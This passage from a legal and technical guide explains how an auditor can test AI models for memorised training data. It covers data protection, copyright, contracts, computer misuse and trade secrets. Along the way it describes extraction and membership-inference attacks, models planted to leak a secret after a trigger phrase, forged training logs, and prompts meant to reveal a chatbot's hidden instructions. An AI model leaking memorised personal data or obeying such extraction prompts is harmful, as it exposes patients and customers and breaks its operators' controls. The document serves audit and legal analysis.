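The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Since the test applies to each person, low average attack success isn't enough. An attack on the hospital's model could have an AUC of only 0.51, and the model could still fail the test because of one patient with a rare complication.

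The EDPB says an outsider might realistically use membership inference, and partly for that reason expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. It doesn't say whether a successful membership test alone would make a model non-anonymous. For the HIV clinic it arguably would, because the EDPB counts data deduced from a model as extracted, and membership there reveals a diagnosis, whereas membership in a set of sofa reviews would reveal much less.

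Developers can also test a model against these attacks to support a claim that it is anonymous. The Opinion lists membership inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction among the attacks worth testing, and differential privacy among the protective measures. But it warns that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried.

Che and colleagues set up language models that output a secret word for word after a reserved trigger phrase, and standard loss-based audits did not detect this. Membership scores are also a poor guide to what ordinary models leak. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, the scores' AUC for predicting which planted details could be extracted was only 0.54 to 0.69. The hospital would need to test extraction separately.

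The hospital would also need good records. If an authority can't confirm from them that the hospital's measures were effective, it may conclude that the hospital has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no attack has succeeded. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than a public one.

The Opinion gives the retailer a legal reason to audit its contractor. A company that deploys a model containing personal data should assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, in more detail where the risks are greater. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful under that regulation.

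#### Anonymous to whom?

In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), with comments due by 30 October. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the draft follows the EU Court of Justice in treating anonymity as relative. The same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If the auditor recovers a complaint with an order number but no name, it may be anonymous to her but personal to the retailer, which can look up the number.

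Another law firm, Slaughter and May, describes a simpler option in the draft of treating data as personal for everybody, even if some parties couldn't identify anyone from it. An auditor should probably do this because she will have to show her findings to people who know more than she does.

The relative approach is contentious. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing it into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The news service MLex reports that business groups welcomed the proposal, while the EDPB and the regulator for the EU's institutions strongly urged member states to reject it. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, welcomes their attention to context but argues that the resulting procedure is so burdensome that it simplifies little.

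Organisations that call their data anonymous already risk penalties if it isn't. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that wasn't anonymous. More rules may follow. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Council planned to adopt guidelines in November 2026 that cover leaks of training data.

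### The auditor's own duties

An auditor who samples a model thousands of times and finds real customers' data in the output is processing that data herself. Before she starts, she and the retailer should agree on which of them decides how to use the data, because that party has most of the legal duties.

She also needs a lawful basis. For the retailer's audit, the most likely one is *legitimate interest*, for which the EDPB sets three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive way would achieve the same end. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Checking whether the contractor removed customers' names would probably qualify, but prompting the model just to see what comes out probably wouldn't.

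Collecting outputs from the hospital's model requires further legal justification because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data except in certain cases, such as with the patient's explicit consent. The Court of Justice has also held that when someone collects a batch of data that can't be separated at the time, the prohibition covers the whole batch if even one item is sensitive. Thousands of unsorted outputs from the HIV clinic's model could easily be such a batch.

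If a patient asks about her own letter, consent is straightforward, but the auditor must check that the request doesn't come from an insurer posing as her. The auditor should be just as careful with the answer, because a false positive would put a healthy person on record as an HIV patient, and the EDPB counts inaccurate inferences about a person as personal data too.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, concern developers who collect training data, but much of their advice also suits an auditor. They recommend setting precise criteria before collecting anything and filtering out what isn't needed. They also note that the collector must tell people about the processing, but may not have to contact each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

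For the retailer's auditor, this might mean the following:

- She writes down the question and the number of samples in advance. If the question is whether names remained in the data, ten confirmed customers answer it as well as ten thousand, so she stops at ten.
- A program compares the outputs with the retailer's records and saves only the matches. She reads as few of them as she can.
- She doesn't send recovered text to a commercial language model for sorting. She can run an open-weight model on her own machine instead.
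- She encrypts the examples she needs as evidence, limits who can open them and sets a date for deletion.
- Her report gives counts and redacted examples, and leaves out any prompt that would let readers repeat the extraction.

An auditor shouldn't hold back a serious finding until the audit report is ready. If a leak amounts to a personal data breach, the organisation responsible generally has 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The audit contract should say whom to contact about a serious finding, and it may also restrict what the auditor can test or disclose.

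### Letting a trusted party look

Most of these difficulties arise because an outsider is trying to infer something that the hospital could look up. A regulator, or a firm that both sides trust, could search the training file for a patient's letter inside the hospital's network and report only the answer. This would not require a threshold or reference models. The same arrangement would suit the competitor. It would provide its help pages and the contractor his file, and the trusted party would tell both how many pages matched without showing either the other's text.

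Even counts alone can expose someone. If the auditor asks how many of 100 named people are in the file, then asks about 99 of them, the difference reveals whether the remaining person is a patient. The trusted party should refuse questions about small groups, limit overlapping questions, or add a little noise to each count, as in differential privacy.

The trusted party must also check that the file is the one the contractor used. Kong and colleagues describe a procedure called *proof-of-learning*, in which the developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data used between them. The verifier starts from each saved copy, repeats the training step and checks that the result is close to the next copy. But Kong and colleagues also constructed forged logs designed to pass this check. Forgery would be harder if the contractor had deposited a cryptographic commitment to the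 data and its order of use before training began.

The hospital can also plant letters about invented patients as canaries, each containing a random number for the auditor to extract. Because the patients are invented, she can publish everything she recovers. Che and colleagues' limit shows why the secrets must be hard to guess. Suppose the auditor gets one guess at each secret and recovers 30% of them. If the secrets are diagnoses drawn from a list of 20, that result rules out only values of ε below about 1.8. If they are random nine-digit numbers, it rules out every value below about 19.5.

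Invented letters can show how easily the model leaks similar letters, but the trusted party still has to open the file to check whether the hospital used the letters of patients who had refused.

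## Copyright, contracts and trade secrets

The competitor's help pages contain no personal data, so data protection law won't help the competitor, but copyright might. The contractor could have copied a page in three places: in his training file, in the model if it memorised the page, and in a reply if the model writes the page out for a customer. A positive membership test is evidence only of the copy in the training file. A long verbatim extraction is evidence of all three, although lawyers disagree about whether a page memorised by a model counts as a copy. For any of the three, the competitor must show that the contractor took its wording, because copyright doesn't protect facts, such as that a shop accepts returns for 30 days.

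### Is a memorised text a copy?

Two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user.

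According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, asking for the lyrics of a named song reliably produced a copy or near-copy. The Munich court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. An auditor insists on a long, distinctive match for the same reason. The court also had grey-box evidence. According to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%.

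Small differences in per-token probability greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 99%, the model writes the whole passage in about 61% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per token it does so about once in 200 attempts, and at 50% about once in 10¹⁵. The model may have memorised the passage in all three cases, but a customer would be likely to see it only in the first.

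OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling a training set, but not memorisation. Meese says that the exception didn't apply to the training, while according to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment allows training that doesn't lead to memorisation. On Open Future's reading, the competitor would gain little in Munich from a membership test alone, because the contractor may have been free to train on its pages. Extracting the pages from the model would help more, because it would show memorisation, which the exception doesn't cover.

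The court granted an injunction and held OpenAI liable for damages, but the judgment was not yet final when the law firm Osborne Clarke described it.

In the English case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty withdrew a central part of its claim because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, so the court never decided whether the training was lawful. Getty's remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this claim because, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

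Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work. If that argument succeeds, a claimant might only need to show that making the model involved unlawful copying, without extracting anything from it. Membership tests would then matter more in England than extraction.

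The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had produced on request, while the English High Court had no such evidence about the photographs in its case. But the courts also reasoned differently, as the Munich court asked whether the lyrics could be recovered from the model and the High Court asked what the weights contained.

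The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a company that makes music-generating software. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found four kinds of infringement involving six songs. One was memorisation in the model, which the court compared to storing a picture as a JPEG or a song as an MP3. Those files also discard some of the original and keep only numbers from which a program rebuilds an approximation.

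Comparing a model's weights to an MP3 file answers the objection that nobody can find a song by inspecting the weights, since an MP3 file stores a song that nobody can recognize from its raw data. However, an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while a model may reproduce a text in most attempts, in one in a billion, or only when given the first half. A court that relies on the comparison still has to decide how likely a model must be to reproduce a text for its weights to count as containing a copy.

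Okoń writes in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most scholars in Germany and elsewhere regard memorisation as reproduction. A minority disagree because they think particular works cannot be identified within a model's parameters. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the text and data mining exception by treating incidental memorisation as infringement.

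No US court has decided when a model contains a copy of a work. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely rule under current law, but not a good one. Under this rule, showing that a model has memorised a passage would not always show that it contains a legal copy. With token probabilities, an auditor can detect memorised passages that she would never get by sampling, but no court would call such passages straightforward to extract.

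### Does it matter how the auditor got the text out?

The best-known American dispute about prompting is the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper filed its complaint in December 2023 and attached examples of GPT-4 reproducing long stretches of its articles, generally when prompted with an article's opening. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. It also said that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT this way.

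In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that the outputs were substantially similar to the articles. The ruling was a modest victory for the plaintiff, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which are much better evidence of what ordinary users receive than the outputs either side obtained with its own prompts.

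OpenAI's objection is weak as an argument against memorisation. A model that had never seen an article would not produce its next five paragraphs from the first one alone, even in a million attempts and however odd the prompt. The objection is stronger as an argument against harm, because a reader is unlikely to cancel a subscription if getting an article from the model means pasting in a third of it and trying a thousand times.

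Failure to extract a work from a model can weaken the copyright owner's case. In 2025, the judge in several authors' lawsuit against Meta noted that even prompts designed to extract text had produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. He therefore rejected the argument that Meta's Llama models harmed the authors by repeating their books.

The competitor's auditor should run two experiments and report them separately. In the first, she asks ordinary customers' questions, such as how to return a sofa, and counts how often the model reproduces a help page. If this never happens in 3,000 conversations, she can be 95% confident that the rate for such questions is below about 0.1%. In the second, she supplies the openings of help pages and samples many continuations. For each match, she should record the full prompt, the number of attempts and the settings, because the other side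 will ask for them.

She also has to rule out retrieval. Many chatbots search the web or a document store before they answer, so they can quote a page that was never in their training data. Google's Gemini does this, and its retrieval of news articles led to the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. She can check for retrieval by asking about a page that the competitor published that morning. If the model quotes it, the text didn't come from training.

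### When proof of training is enough

A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, accused Google of training on its articles and reproducing them in answers. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union but doesn't bind it, gave his opinion on the case in November 2026. The Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it. Szpunar recommended that the Court refuse to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles.

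An outsider's membership test of a large commercial model has no reliable false positive rate, so it would not have reliably supplied the missing evidence. Like Company would have done better to put a random mark in its articles beforehand. Even then, the evidence would have met only one of Szpunar's objections. The other was that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's special right covers. That right wouldn't help the competitor, because furniture help pages aren't press publications. Ordinary copyright might, since Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also argues that using protected works for training involves reproducing them, though he warns that some of his views on training are provisional.

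A copyright claimant can win even if a tool never outputs the copied material, as in the American case *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. The tool showed users court opinions but no headnotes, so an extraction attack would have found little. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that an appeals court ruled against Ross in September 2026. The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that training a competing product on them was not *fair use*, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying.

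The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In 2025, two lower courts in California had accepted that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them, though one emphasised how little evidence the authors had offered about the market for their books. The competitor could point out that the contractor used its help pages to build customer service for a rival. The contractor would answer that the competitor sells furniture, not help pages, and so has lost no sales of what he copied.

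Thomson Reuters obtained Ross's training material and compared it with the headnotes, so it also didn't have to infer what Ross had trained on. The *Times* likewise got to inspect OpenAI's training data during its lawsuit. An auditor's findings may therefore be most useful early in a lawsuit, for persuading a court to make the developer disclose its training data.

### Contracts

An auditor may not be allowed to run the test, even if it could prove the copying. She first needs to check which contracts bind her. The retailer's auditor may be bound by both the retailer's contract with the contractor and the base developer's terms of use.

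OpenAI's consumer terms published in December 2024, which are typical, prohibited users from automatically extracting data or output, trying to discover the models' underlying components, or bypassing protective measures. The ban on discovering components didn't apply where the law overrode it. Sampling a model 10,000 times with a script would arguably break the first rule even if every prompt were harmless. The usual penalty is losing the account, which may be an auditor's only access to the model.

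The EU's Software Directive lets a lawful user of a computer program observe, study and test how it works to find out the ideas behind it, provided she is using the program in ways she is entitled to. Contract terms that forbid this have no effect. But it's unclear whether a model's weights count as a computer program, and someone who types into a chat window may not be a lawful user of the program behind it.

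### Computer misuse and circumvention

Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone exceeds her access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to her, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. An auditor who sends strange prompts through a public chat window is therefore probably acting within her authorised access, while one who guesses a password to reach a contractor's training server is clearly not.

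The dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, shows how little this may protect her. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ probably hadn't broken the computer-misuse statute, but later that year a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Continuing after being blocked is riskier still. In an earlier case, another company broke the statute by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses.

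Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and an audit that checks a model for copied help pages may not count as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was written without a defence for good-faith research, so an auditor there should have written permission.

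A separate American law forbids people to bypass a technical measure, such as a password, that controls access to a copyrighted work. It remains unsettled whether training a model to refuse to recite lyrics, or adding a filter that blocks long quotations, counts as such a measure. In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to cover tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress declined, largely because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from this law.

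Developers also have to respect technical barriers when they collect training data. The Munich court rejected Suno's defences partly because the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to collect the songs.

### Trade secrets

The contractor's training file and scoring rule may be trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The law mostly favours an auditor who works them out for herself. Under American federal law, reverse engineering is not an improper way of learning a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive likewise allows people to observe, study or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they are under a valid duty not to.

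If the retailer's contract forbids reverse engineering, the retailer's own auditor may act unlawfully by inferring the scoring rule. The competitor never signed that contract, so making the same inference from a public chat window could be lawful, provided the window's terms don't contain a similar ban.

Whether extracting data is trade secret theft can depend on how much is taken. Compulife, an American company, ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes one at a time, and its rivals used a program to collect millions of them. In 2020 an appeals court held that this could be theft of the trade secret in the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The rivals eventually lost. Extracting one transcript to check whether the contractor removed the names is quite different from reconstructing his whole training set.

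Companies have begun to make similar claims about prompts. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot company, accused a rival of stealing trade secrets by sending prompts designed to reveal the chatbot's hidden instructions. It also alleged breach of contract, computer misuse and circumvention. An auditor should assume a hostile contractor could make all four claims at once.

However, the contractor would have trouble calling everything in his file a secret. The competitor published its help pages, and the support transcripts belong to the retailer. At most, he could claim as secret his selection and arrangement of this material, or text he wrote himself. The EU directive also excuses a person who reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest, but it doesn't give a general right to investigate.

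### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these risks deter useful research. They propose a legal safe harbor, in which companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting problems. They also propose a technical safe harbor, in which companies stop closing these people's accounts, and an independent body such as a university decides in advance who qualifies or hears appeals afterwards. The technical safe harbor matters because a company can close a researcher's account within an hour, long before it considers suing.

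Both proposals rely on companies' promises. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published standard wording companies can use to authorise good-faith AI research. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so if the contractor adopted it, the company whose base model he used could still close the account. A promise to protect research into safety flaws may also not cover a rights holder who is collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

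### When the developer has to disclose the data

An auditor has less to infer when the law makes developers publish what they trained on, as the EU's AI Act does for anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. In the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets, describe any user data and synthetic data, and name the most heavily scraped web domains. Large companies list the top 10% of domains by volume, and smaller ones list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

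The auditor could learn from such a summary whether the base model's developer scraped the competitor's site. That would help her separate what the base model memorized from what the contractor added. But a furniture shop's domain may well not be listed, and the summary doesn't list individual pages.

The contractor himself probably has no such duty. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Suppose the original developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, and the contractor fully fine-tunes it for three epochs on 10,000 transcripts of 250 tokens each. He trains on 7.5 million tokens, and he would need more than about 5 trillion to become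 a provider. Even then, he would have to summarise only the data he had added.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state to post a general description of their training data. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, and it lists fine-tuning that materially changes the system's performance as an example. A contractor whose model serves Californian shoppers could therefore have to publish a description even though EU law requires nothing from him.

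If his description had said "customer-service transcripts, licensed from a client", an auditor who then extracted a competitor's help page would have shown that the description was false. That is easier to explain to a court than a p-value. But the law doesn't require a list of documents, and a vague description might satisfy it. Even so, the AI company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

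### One test, three people who want it

Suppose the retailer and the contractor are in the EU. The retailer, the competitor and a data protection authority all want to run the same test. A program would send the openings of 200 documents to both the contractor's model and the base model, collect 50 continuations of each opening from each model, and look for long matches. That takes 10,000 prompts per model.

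The retailer can get permission for the test most easily, because it is the contractor's customer and can write the test into the contract. The clause should permit automated sampling and attempts to extract training text, require the contractor to supply token probabilities and name the base model, and override any ban on reverse engineering. If the retailer signed without such a clause, it should ask for written consent before the auditor starts. A refusal does not show that the contractor copied anything, but the retailer can decline to renew the contract. The contractor can't waive the base developer's terms, so if he tuned a commercial model, the auditor also needs its developer's permission. If the base model is open-weight, she can run her own copy under its licence.

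The competitor has no contract to rely on. It can ask about returns in the retailer's chat window like any other visitor, within the site's terms, and keep dated records of the replies. It shouldn't send 10,000 automated prompts, because the retailer would pay for them and would probably block the sender. Continuing after a block risks a computer-misuse claim.

The competitor doesn't need the full test. Under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a claimant who presents reasonably available evidence can ask a court to order the other side to produce specified evidence it controls, with protection for confidential information. Courts can also order measures to preserve evidence before a case begins. Two or three long, distinctive matches to ordinary questions might be enough to get the training file, or to have a court-appointed expert run the test. The competitor could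 also ask the retailer to have its auditor include the help pages. The retailer has good reason to agree, since its own website is showing customers the copied text.

**The data protection authority** has the strongest powers. Under the GDPR, it can audit the contractor, order him to provide information, and obtain access to personal data and the equipment used to process it. Neither his terms of use nor his trade secrets would let him refuse outright. But the authority can use these powers only to enforce data protection law. It could run the test with the openings of customers' messages to see whether the model outputs their names and addresses, but it would have no authority to run the test with help pages on the competitor's behalf.

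The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, couldn't easily fill that gap. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to these models and evaluate them, but the contractor doesn't count as a provider because his modification was small. The Office could examine whether the base model's developer has a copyright policy and an adequate training summary. But under the Act it should not check the training data work by work, so the competitor would still have to go to court over its pages.
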